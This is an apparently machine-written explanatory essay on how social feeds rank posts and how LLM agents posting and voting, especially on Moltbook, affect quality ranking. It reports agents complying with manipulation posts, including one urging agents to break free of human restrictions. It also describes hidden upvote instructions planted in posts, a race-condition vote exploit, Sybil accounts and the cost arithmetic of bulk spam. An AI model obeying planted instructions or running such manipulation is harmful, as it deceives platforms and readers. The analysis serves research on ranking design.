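# Ranking machine-generated content for quality instead of engagement

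## How feeds rank posts, and what changes when agents post and vote

A social media feed is a list of posts that a program called a recommender system assembles for each user. Large platforms hold far more posts than anyone could read, so the program picks a few dozen and puts them in order. Most recommender systems rank posts by engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and viewing time that a post has drawn or that the system predicts it will draw. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, accept that engagement is often a good guide to what people want, but argue that ranking by it encourages people to write misleading and sensational posts, which they call engagement-bait.

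Software agents make this problem harder. An agent is a program built on a language model that reads, posts, votes or writes corrections with little or no human involvement in each act. Because agents can produce posts and reactions at almost no cost, a ranking based on reactions will favor whoever runs the most agents, unless something else in the system stops them. Platforms and researchers have developed three main alternatives to engagement ranking, but largely for feeds in which people did the writing and judging.

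### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example, because the company has published parts of its ranking code several times since March 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version and describes four stages. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Models then predict how the user will react to each post. Filters, which run before and after the ranking, remove posts that are too old, already seen, or flagged for safety. The last stage mixes in advertisements and account suggestions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the code X published in August 2026, 50 posts survive the scoring in that version and 35 reach the user.

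The ranking stage rests on one formula:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to the post in a particular way, such as liking it or replying to it, and each w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights reflect the platform's judgment about how much each reaction should count.

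Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A provocative post has a 2% chance of getting a like and a 5% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.52. A useful post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.10. The provocative post ranks higher, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the useful one. The useful post would rank higher only if the platform weighted a reply at less than two thirds of a like.

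X uses this ten-to-one ratio between replies and likes. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply or a quote, and 20 for copying the post's link. With these weights, the two posts score 0.26 and 0.05. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, which would have put the scores further apart, at about 0.69 and 0.09.

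X's model also predicts unwelcome reactions, which lower a post's score. The January 2026 version predicted 15 reactions, including blocks, mutes and reports, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A report now has a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that one report does not cancel 468 likes, contrary to a claim that went round, because the formula uses the chance that this user will like or report the post, not counts of past likes and reports. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be huge for the prediction to affect the total at all. For the same reason, the weight on replies is poor evidence that X considers a reply ten times as valuable as a like.

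How a feed scores posts matters because people are more likely to choose from the top of a list. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of ten posts from r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read further. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post at different ranks. Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the list cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Only 27 participants (4.6%) named position as a reason for their choices. People rated a post as equally relevant, trustworthy and well made wherever it appeared.

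Chan and colleagues also hid the vote and comment counts from some participants, and this made no detectable difference to what people picked. If that holds in live feeds, fake votes influence readers mainly by raising a post's rank, and few readers are persuaded by the count itself. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of rank, because every post in the experiment had already reached a trending feed, so participants never compared a popular post with an ignored one.

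### Three meanings of quality

Whether a ranking "works" depends on what it is supposed to find, and people use the word quality for at least three things.

What users say they value can differ from what their behaviour suggests. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard psychological scale of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared each person's answers with the posts in their "Following" feed, which shows accounts they chose, and their "For You" feed, which the software ranks. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into the For You feed than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with, and to the software counting an angry reply as interest.

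Another meaning of quality is accuracy, but a platform can rarely measure it when a feed has to rank a post, because nobody has checked the claim yet. Li and Gao instead labelled posts by the reputation of the websites that the posts linked to, a rough method that covered only 2.2% of their 40 million posts about the 2024 US election.

The remaining meaning is approval across viewpoints, meaning that people who usually disagree all think well of the post. Ovadya and Thorburn compare two simple feeds to show how this differs from engagement. The engagement feed ranks a post higher for a user when similar users like it, whatever everyone else thinks. The other feed looks for approval from two opposing camps, so the post both camps like comes first and the most divisive one comes last.

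A ranking may do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. Both camps may approve of a false rumour about a celebrity, and an accurate correction may infuriate one of them. A feed built on stated values could end up telling people only what they already believe, a risk noted in the 715-user study. A result in a ranking's favour therefore means little until one knows which quality the researchers measured.

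Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking to test whether different engagement weights would improve the quality of what it shows. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74% shifted exposure towards websites with poor reputations. They got better results from a formula that scales down a post's score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. At its stricter settings, this formula cut the share of exposure going to low-reputation sources by about 8%.

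They argue that a like takes one click while a reply takes reading and thought, so a plain sum lets many quick reactions make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. The data partly support this. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 46% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts from reputable sources, compared with 33% on posts from low-reputation sources. But Michael Bernstein, senior author of the 715-user study, points out that people sometimes engage with a post because it makes them angry. A reply therefore isn't necessarily a sign of careful thought. Agents weaken the argument further, since a program can write a thoughtful-looking reply about as easily as it can click a button.

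### Three alternatives to engagement

Ranking by stated preference orders posts by what users say they value, either in general or in particular posts. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they have to predict most of the answers from a small sample.

Bridging gives a higher score to content when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Past ratings can show who usually disagrees, so nobody has to declare a party.

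Community Notes is X's system for crowd-written corrections. Contributors propose notes on posts and rate each other's notes, and a bridging score determines which notes X shows to everyone. The system is meant to promote accuracy, but the score measures agreement among raters. Other platforms have copied the system.

### What agents change

The first effect of agents is to reduce the effort of writing. Someone who wants attention no longer has to choose one provocative post to spend an evening on, because an agent can write hundreds. Platforms do have defences against volume. X's 2026 code, for example, lowers the score of each further post by the same author in a user's feed. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%.

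That rule protects the feed only if each author has one account. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one operator runs and presents as independent people or agents. Under X's rule, four equally good posts from one account keep a combined score worth about 2.4 posts, while the same four posts from four accounts keep all 4. To help newcomers, X also sometimes lifts one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. New Sybil accounts would qualify too if they got past X's spam filters.

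People ran Sybil accounts by hand long before language models existed, but agents remove that labour. Each account can have its own style and history, and can hold a conversation when somebody questions it. Not every agent is a Sybil account, since someone may openly run a single agent.

Agents can also vote, and on a feed that sorts by votes, every automated upvote directly affects the ranking. X's formula adds up predictions about one user and contains no vote count, so the effect there is less direct. But Li and Gao note that the 2023 model's inputs included a post's author and engagement history, and the platform trains its models on past reactions, so enough false reactions could distort the predictions. The published code does not show how many it would take.

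A human writer who wants to know which of two versions of a post will do better usually has to publish one and wait. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that outsiders could not run the ranking models because the company had withheld them to protect users' privacy. X's head of product has since said that people outside the company can run the ranker and the score themselves, according to an August 2026 TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. An agent could therefore draft a hundred versions of a post, score each one for the sort of reader it wants to reach, and publish the one that scores highest.

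The copy would be imperfect because each score is specific to one user and depends on that user's history. Bekavac and Mayer also caution that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a platform runs. An operator with many accounts can instead publish all the versions and see which one ranks highest.

### When a measure becomes a target

Economists call the resulting problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure loses its value once people aim at it. A platform can learn something about a post from its replies as long as people write posts for other reasons. Once writers know that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, some of them will write whatever gets replies, such as a leading question or a deliberate mistake that readers rush to correct. The number of replies then goes up without serving readers any better. Only a few days after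 X's weights became public, Hutchinson shared them with social media managers in an article about how to work within the system.

Narayanan acknowledged the risk of gaming in 2023 but did not think it justified secrecy, since a platform can detect manipulation and adjust its ranking. But adjusting the weights alone may achieve little. When Li and Gao ran X's 2026 weights through their simulation, the posts ranked in almost the same order as with the 2023 weights (a rank correlation of 0.995).

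The same law applies to the alternatives, because they also turn quality into a number that an agent can aim at. A survey answer is harder to fake than a click only if the platform knows a person gave it. Approval from both camps is harder to collect than approval from one, but an operator could place accounts in each camp, or have an agent try phrasings until both camps approve of one.

How much of this happens depends on whether people or agents write the posts and whether people or agents judge them. The evidence for each of the four combinations comes from different sources.

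| Who writes | Who rates | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | Ordinary feeds, and Community Notes as X first ran it |
| Agents | People | Agents' posts in human feeds, and notes by AI writers that human contributors rate |
| People | Agents | Language-model labels that filter people's posts |
| Agents | Agents | Moltbook, a social network for agents, and laboratory simulations |

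When people rate what agents write, human judgment still decides the outcome, and the danger is that an agent can search for whatever wins the raters over. If a language model rates what people write, the danger comes from the rater instead. In X's 2025 code, for example, the company's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam, violent, gore or adult content, and four filters remove the posts it labels. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of these labels in the release. The model makes the judgment internally, and the code receives only the label. The filters are off by default in the published version, so it is unclear from the code whether X uses them.

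When agents both post and vote, no human judgment enters the ranking unless someone outside the system checks the results. A platform can also reach this point without knowing it. Sybil accounts may cast a growing share of the votes it believes come from people, and it may be unable to tell from the ratings alone.

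## Observations of platforms where agents post and vote

Moltbook is a social network modeled on Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while people can only read. Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta later bought it.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's public data up to 6 October 2026 and counted 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents. The number of active agents peaked soon after launch at about 124,000 a week. It has since dropped more than tenfold, though the remaining agents still publish about 10,000 posts a day.

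### How an agent visits the site

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs on a computer and connects to a language model. Its scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moltbook uses this schedule. When someone adds the site to an agent, the installation file has the agent add a Moltbook visit to its checklist. On each visit, the agent downloads a page of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them in order. It checks the feed and may comment or post.

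Voting can also be a step in an agent's checklist. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one such checklist from an experiment on the site. The agent fetches the 25 newest posts, picks three that interest it, comments, upvotes everything it finds interesting, and follows any account whose content it has upvoted several times.

Upvotes add to the author's karma, a running score for each account. Agents can sort the feed by "new", "top", "rising" or "hot". A hot feed is supposed to weigh votes against age, so popular posts rise and then sink as they get older. This is a simpler form of engagement ranking than X's because it counts votes already cast.

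### What the votes recorded

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. The median post had no upvotes, and comments did worse, with 97.3% receiving none. Agents almost never downvoted, and 99.1% of posts had no downvotes. The collection contained 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit.

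When a post drew comments, the first arrived after a median of 55 seconds. But 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and in 85.6% of threads no comment got a reply. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative link between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. The researchers conclude that the site looks like a social network but doesn't function as one, and that its votes don't indicate quality.

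Karma was extremely concentrated. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and 1 when a single account has everything, was 0.935 (the same paper gives 0.966 elsewhere). The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts.

A software flaw explains at least part of this. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, describe a post that explained how to exploit the voting system, with working code that sent 50 vote requests at once. Such attacks exploit a race condition. The program checks whether an account has already voted before it records the new vote, so 50 requests that arrive together can all pass the check before it records any. *The Lobster Tank*, a blogger's analysis of about 200,000 posts, compares accounts' karma with the upvotes their posts received. For well-regarded writers the two roughly matched. An account called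 agent_smith, apparently the same one that tops the Passau list, had 235,871 karma and 53 upvotes. It was one of 39 accounts with nearly identical names, which look like Sybil accounts.

The Gini figure partly measures a bug, so it is poor evidence of how agents distribute approval when the counting works. The same problem may explain a disagreement between studies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no correlation between karma and follower counts (0.001, where 1 is a perfect match). *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.43 and treats karma as a sign of trust between agents. A few accounts with enormous fake totals could hide a real correlation in one sample and be missing from the other.

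Votes may carry some signal about quality. The claim that they carry none rests largely on weak correlations between a post's upvotes and its length (0.063) or whether it contains a link (0.018). Such correlations summarize the data poorly when more than half of all posts have zero votes and a handful have thousands. *The Lobster Tank* reports that posts under 50 characters received 1.5 upvotes on average, while posts over 2,000 characters received 6.9. However, longer posts may come from better-known accounts, and length is only a rough proxy for quality.

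*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) offers a cleaner test of whether votes contain information. The researchers used nine weeks of Moltbook activity to test how well nine recommendation methods could predict which new forums each agent would join in the tenth week. A plain list of the most popular forums did as well as the best of the other methods. Its top ten guesses included about 2.3% of the forums agents went on to join, which is low, partly because most agents visit very few forums. When the researchers weighted activity by the karma it had earned, the figure rose to 5.3%. Votes therefore helped to predict where agents would go next, which makes them a measure of attention, but this result doesn't show whether the posts in those forums were any good.

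### Which posts reached the top

*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security company Zenity, reports that in the site's early weeks some posts stayed near the top of Moltbook's hot feed for over 17 days. Moltbook's public code refers to a Reddit-style formula that should have pushed them down, so either the live site ran something else or the formula wasn't working.

The feed of new posts, by contrast, changed too quickly. Automated cryptocurrency adverts arrived in the main forum every few seconds, and at the worst times an ordinary post dropped out of the newest 15 in less than a minute. An agent that checked the feed every half hour would almost certainly miss it. Zenity estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes to reach the top ten of the hot feed, and few could collect that many before they dropped out of sight. Votes could hardly separate good posts from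 bad ones if most posts disappeared before any voter saw them.

Zenity also noticed that a second upvote from the same agent cancels the first. Agents kept returning to the same stuck posts and could comment again on each visit. Some of these posts accumulated between 43,000 and 113,000 comments.

In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe a post that reached the top. Its title predicted that it would get a lot of upvotes and become number one in the main forum, and apologised for tricking agents into voting. When they recorded it, the post had 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes. They think it worked because agents tend to go along with direct, confident claims. This is a guess, as they couldn't see why any agent voted, and the race condition, which was public knowledge at about that time, is another possible explanation.

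Asking for votes generally did not work. *The Lobster Tank* describes an account that published the same greeting almost 1,900 times, each copy with a hidden instruction telling agents to upvote it. These posts averaged 0.2 upvotes, compared with 3.8 across the site.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents rewarded posts that tried to manipulate or attack other agents. In nine days of data, posts flagged for this by pattern matching had an average score of 309, about six times the 51 of ordinary posts. The four highest-scoring posts on the site were all manipulation attempts, including one that urged agents to break free of their human-made restrictions.

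The sixfold figure depends heavily on those four posts, whose scores ran from about 586,000 to 731,000 and total nearly 2.8 million. The researchers flagged fewer than 16,000 items, so the four posts must account for more than half of the 309-point average. The scores are also hard to believe. The highest is about 27 times the number of agents in the data set. In the Passau collection, which covers the same days and more, the highest count on any post is 7,858. Either Moltbook corrected the scores before the Passau team collected them, or that collection lacks the posts. Flagged posts also drew about twice as many comments as ordinary ones (8.0 against 3.8). This is the safer estimate because it does not depend on the vote count, although bots inflated comment numbers too.

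How agents replied to the attacks may matter more than the scores. Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of responses as defensive, such as a warning or a report, and 4.9% as compliant, while 17% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. On a site that ranks by engagement, a thoughtful reply to a manipulative post can help spread it, just as an angry reply does on X.

The near-absence of downvotes makes this worse, because almost nothing held bad posts back. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the ten accounts with the most harmful content had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1. The ratio across all posts and comments on the site was about 200 to 1, so the accounts' high ratio mainly reflects how rarely agents downvoted anything, rather than approval of harmful content.

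### Limits, filters and advice

Because every agent downloads its instructions from Moltbook, the company can change the behaviour of the whole population by editing a file. Zerhoudi and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. They retrieved 41 old versions of the site's instruction files from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, identified six changes, and compared activity in the week before and after each one. They had only four days of data after the last change.

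| Change in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January: limit on comments per day | No visible effect |
| 5 February: visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32%, as posts multiplied |
| 8 February: caps on what a new account can do on its first day | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February: ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
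| 25 February: maths puzzle before a post appears, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March: redesigned checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The researchers conclude that agents respond to hard limits but not to soft guidance. Moltbook's reference file had encouraged agents to upvote good posts from the start, with little effect. After the March checklist explicitly told them to upvote, the share of comments with at least one upvote rose. The researchers think agents treat "you should" as background and "step 3: do this" as a task.

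The evidence for this conclusion is stronger on the caps for new accounts than on upvoting. The caps caused a sudden collapse in comments and exploration, which they restricted, while the number of posts, which they barely limited, hardly changed. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Four days of data on such a volatile site cannot show that the new instruction caused either change.

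Some of the supposed hard limits were also only written instructions, and agents could still post despite them. The cryptocurrency filter was a line in the installation file telling agents not to post such material in the main forum. The researchers attribute the fall in posting in March mostly to another line, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." A better distinction may be whether an instruction is in the text that agents act on at each visit, and whether it tells them to do or avoid something specific.

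A written rule also works only on agents whose operators let them follow it, and people who run spam accounts can ignore it. The share of cryptocurrency posts in the main forum fell by less than five percentage points after the ban, since other posting was falling too, and by late February it had risen back to 53%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect that the promoters had found a way past the puzzle or were exploiting the looser rules on following. A limit that the server enforces is harder to evade, though Sybil accounts get around it, as they do X's rule on repeated posts.

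### Whether votes change what agents write

If agents adjust their writing to what earns votes, a vote-based ranking would shape the content as well as sort it. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for this effect in a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% for those with a karma of five. The researchers read this as evidence that social rewards make agents, especially popular ones, post more.

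The analysis had no comparison group, and the pattern could arise even if agents didn't respond to votes. If an agent's best-received post fell at a random point in its history, about half of its posts would come later anyway, so 60% is a modest excess. The platform also had the most voters just after launch. Early posts would then collect the most votes, and an agent that kept posting at the same rate would produce most of its posts after its best-received one.

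Feng and colleagues also used a program to score how similar in meaning each agent's posts were to the persona on its profile. Of the 9,214 agents with enough data, 71% wrote posts less similar to their persona after their most upvoted post than before it, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Similarity tended to fall more for agents whose most upvoted post had a higher score.

Part of this drift would probably have happened anyway. The same researchers show that agents' output moves away from their personas over their first week on the site, whatever votes they receive. In February, agents also published many posts containing only a line of code that claimed units of a cryptocurrency token. These made up 57% of all posts in the data, with 356,389 on 9 February alone. An agent that began publishing them after its best-received post would appear to have abandoned its persona,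 even if votes had not influenced the change.

Agents' profiles on Moltbook predict almost nothing about their behavior. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a forum that matched their profile. Li and colleagues added the profile texts to their forum predictions and got no consistent improvement. Ranking by stated preference would therefore have little useful information if it relied on these profiles.

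### Signs of a healthier site

The Passau study covers only the first 40 days, which were chaotic. Later, longer studies give reasons to think better of the site. De Marzo and colleagues, with eight months of data, found that the agents' collective behaviour resembles that of people in several measurable ways. Activity is very unequal, with a few posts drawing huge discussions and most drawing very little. Attention also fades much as earlier research found on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The pattern held in each of the seven months they checked.

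They also found one clear difference, in how upvotes grow with the number of comments. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. They tested and ruled out four explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing. Zenity observed that a repeated upvote cancels the first, which is another possible cause that those tests did not cover. Downvotes were still rare in October, at 0.31% of 13.5 million votes, so their scarcity was not just a launch problem.

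None of this shows that the feed selected good posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found similar human-like patterns in the first three and a half days, when 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of other messages. Holtz notes that such patterns also appear in non-social networks. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the patterns to agents following majorities and favoring content that is already popular, which would make a bad post gain popularity as easily as a good one. Before their analysis, they also removed posts that spam bots had flooded. These were under 1% of posts but held about half of the stored comments.

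*The Lobster Tank* argues more directly that posts improved. After an early burst of activity ended on 5 February, the share of unique posts rose from 79% to 98%, the average post grew from 697 to 957 characters, and average upvotes rose from 2.5 to 6.5. The blogger concludes that the spammers left and the writers stayed. The analysis also identifies 376 accounts that mostly talked to one another and included nearly all of the writers the blogger admired. Karma rankings had placed them far below accounts with faked scores.

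This picture doesn't fit the site as a whole. The blogger's data contain 57,051 posts for the period from 6 to 20 February, while Feng and colleagues counted six times as many token posts on a single day in that period, so the data must have missed most of those posts. The analysis does show that a good deal of original, longer writing appeared alongside the spam. It also hints that a record of who talks to whom might have identified the better writers when karma did not, although the blogger decided which writers were better.

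### What the records cannot settle

It is often unclear whether an agent wrote a given post on Moltbook. Zenity notes that anyone who runs an agent can tell it to publish an exact text, once or at regular intervals. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns. Even when an agent does write a post, its owner writes the files that set its personality, beliefs and posting habits. A manipulative post may therefore reflect the owner's choice and be weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

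The number of people behind the accounts is just as uncertain. De Marzo and colleagues report that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people controlling the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly 107,000 X accounts linked to agents, almost all with exactly one agent, and inferred that there were no bot farms. But this match may show only that operators opened a new X account for each agent, since X accounts are easy to create and 71% of those found had a default picture and no biography. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, in 13.7% of agents, and their method would miss more careful operators.

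Moltbook's default settings shaped much of the other behaviour observed there. The main forum held 63.4% of all posts in the Passau data, and it was the only forum named in the instruction files' posting examples. New agents are also subscribed to the same few forums by default. If agents crowd into one forum because the instructions name it, their behaviour is weak evidence of what agents would do on a site with different defaults.

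Outside researchers also cannot log which posts each agent was shown. Li and colleagues gave this as their reason for predicting forums instead of individual posts. A post without votes may have been bad, or it may have moved down the feed before any agent loaded it. Laboratory tests of models as raters avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what each model reads.

All the studies describe a single site, Moltbook, with one set of sorting options, some of them apparently broken. Nobody has run it under a different ranking. The studies can therefore show that votes failed to hold back spam and manipulation there, but not that bridging or stated preference would have done better. Bridging might have struggled because the agents almost never downvote, so an algorithm would have to infer which groups disagree from the posts agents upvote and the ones they pass over.

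### People and bots on the same site

Unlike Moltbook, where everyone knows the votes come from software, most platforms will have a mix of agents and people and will have to work out which votes come from software. The relaunched Digg, a site where people share links and vote on them, cut back in 2026, and the company linked the decision to bots. The company's explanation is weaker evidence than voting records, since a new site can also struggle because people stay with the ones they already use.

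## What theory predicts about gaming a ranking

Moltbook's records cover one site under one kind of ranking. To predict how writers would respond to other rankings, researchers build mathematical models in which everyone does whatever benefits them most, and work out what readers end up seeing. The predictions depend heavily on the models' assumptions, some of which are less plausible when the writers are agents.

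### Quality and tricks in the same post

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a feed as a contest between creators. Each creator makes one post and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Readers like quality, dislike tricks, and skip any post that would leave them worse off than reading nothing. The platform picks the post with the highest engagement score among those a reader wouldn't skip. A creator's payoff is the chance of being picked minus the effort the post took.

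Because readers can leave, a creator who keeps adding tricks must eventually add quality too. The easiest way to get a high score is therefore to use as many tricks as readers will tolerate and just enough quality to keep them reading. When readers are all alike and tricks take effort, the posts with the most tricks also have the most quality.

The researchers looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users who had judged tweets from their own feeds. They used the tweet author's apparent anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because likes are a form of engagement, and anger could raise them without improving quality.

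Making tricks more costly can lower the quality of the winning post. Suppose two creators compete for a place worth 1, so neither will spend more than 1. A unit of quality costs 1, and units of quality and tricks raise engagement equally. A post with neither gives the reader a benefit of 1, each unit of quality adds 1, and each unit of tricks subtracts 1. If tricks are free, a creator with a budget of 1 buys one unit of quality and adds two units of tricks, which reduces the reader's benefit to zero. If a unit of tricks costs 0.5, the same budget buys only a third of a unit of quality and one and a third units of tricks. The average quality of the winning post falls from 0.67 to 0.14.

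In the model, competition pushes creators to use every trick that readers will tolerate. The money for those tricks comes out of the budget for quality, so making tricks more expensive makes the feed worse. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve their feeds by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators then spend less effort on guesswork. This runs against the usual worry that publishing a formula invites gaming, but it holds only if readers punish tricks as reliably as they do in the model.

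Engagement ranking stops rewarding quality when readers are too tolerant of tricks. If readers in the example minded each trick only a tenth as much, and a unit of tricks still cost 0.5, creators could spend their entire budgets on tricks without losing any readers, so they would spend nothing on quality. Large differences between readers also lower quality. Each creator then aims at one group and can win only a few readers, so a large investment isn't worthwhile. With N sharply different groups, average quality can be 1/N or less, compared with two thirds if the platform could rank by quality directly. With enough such groups, the platform also gets less engagement than it would by ranking on quality.

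Readers may gain nothing even when quality survives, because creators add tricks until a post is barely worth reading. If the platform picked at random among acceptable posts, creators in the example would publish plain ones, and readers would keep the benefit of 1. When readers are alike and a plain post is worth reading, they always do better under random selection than under engagement ranking. When readers differ, either method can be better for them.

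All of this assumes that readers can judge a post before they read it. If they discover the trick only after reading, or if they are agents that never get annoyed, little limits the tricks. Moltbook's agents, for instance, kept commenting on the same stuck posts at every visit.

### The weight on likes and shares

Engagement ranking can go wrong even when writers aren't strategic. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform with a fixed set of news items, each containing an estimate of some unknown fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People have their own estimates and prefer to click on items from their side of the question. They like or share only items close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so more readily than moderates. The platform counts each click as 1 and each like or share as η (eta), a weight it chooses, and puts the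 most popular items at the top, where they attract still more clicks.

Raising η increases engagement, because items that people want to like and share move up. But people with extreme views supply more than their share of likes, so extreme items move up too. Clicks then shift from the middle of the range towards both ends, and the average item people read is further from the truth. Personalised ranking polarises people's reading further but has little effect on accuracy.

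The predicted loss of accuracy comes partly from the model's assumption that news items and people's own estimates scatter evenly around the truth, which means extreme items are usually wrong. If most people were mistaken about a question, moderate views would be no guide to the truth, and the prediction might not hold.

Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a high η less profitable. They also offer evidence from surveys in Italy and the United States. After Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in early 2018, people who relied on the internet for political news, and Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions and hostility to the other side, compared with people who did not. However, something else may have affected the two groups differently in those years. Randomised experiments on Facebook before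 the 2020 US election changed what people saw without significantly changing their attitudes. Germano and colleagues respond that the three-month experiments may have been too short, and that changing a few people's feeds doesn't show the effect of changing everyone's.

An operator could create the same distortion without changing anyone's opinion, by using agents that like every item with a certain slant. In this model, those agents would have the same effect as a group of unusually enthusiastic extremists.

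### When posting in bulk pays

Neither model lets the number of posts grow, although cheap writing mainly affects volume. A simple condition covers that case. Posting pays when

chance of success × value of a success > cost of the post

Suppose a success, such as a sale, is worth $1 and one post in 1,000 succeeds. Each post then brings in $0.001 on average. A post that costs $0.01 to produce loses money, while one that costs $0.0005 makes a profit, so the operator has a reason to publish as many as possible. Cutting the cost from $0.01 to $0.0005 also lowers the chance of success a post needs to break even from one in 100 to one in 2,000.

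Profits shrink as more operators join in, because readers have limited attention. Suppose readers of a feed produce 1,000 successes a day, worth $1 each, and the ranking can't tell good posts from bad. Posting pays until operators together spend $1,000 a day, which buys 100,000 posts at $0.01 each or 2 million at $0.0005. If the cost per post falls twentyfold, operators make twenty times as many posts, and an honest post's chance of success falls to a twentieth of what it was. To keep the same spam unprofitable, the ranking would have to cut that spam's chance of success twentyfold too.

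A platform can make spam unprofitable by charging for posts. In the example, a fee of $0.001 would be enough. It would barely affect a writer whose posts succeed 5% of the time and so earn five cents each on average, but it would matter more to people who post for no money. It would also fail against spammers who sell something expensive, because if a success is worth $100, each post earns ten cents on average. Traupman describes a related defence, which makes people spend computing time or solve a CAPTCHA (a test that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software) when they open an account. Moltbook's maths puzzle was a defence of this kind.

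Quotas, which X also uses for AI note writers, limit the profit per account. With a quota of ten posts a day, the operator in the example makes half a cent a day from each account. An account that costs $1 to open then takes 200 days to pay for itself, but if accounts are free, the operator opens more of them.

The platform can also reduce what each post earns, as X does when it lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. Suppose the chance of success falls in proportion to the score. The first post is then worth $0.001 on average, the second about $0.0006 and the third about $0.0004. If each post costs $0.0005 to produce, the operator stops after two. But X never reduces a post below 25% of its score, so each one is still worth at least $0.00025. Once the cost falls to $0.0002, every further post is profitable and the rule no longer limits volume.

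The condition leaves out people who post for attention, politics or fun, because the value of their success is hard to measure in dollars. Low costs still matter in their case, because an agent can keep a campaign going long after a person would have lost interest.

### Counting votes when accounts are free

Quotas and fees per account fail if one operator can open any number of accounts. Voting has the same weakness, and mathematicians have proved that no way of counting votes removes it unless the platform has more information than who endorsed whom.

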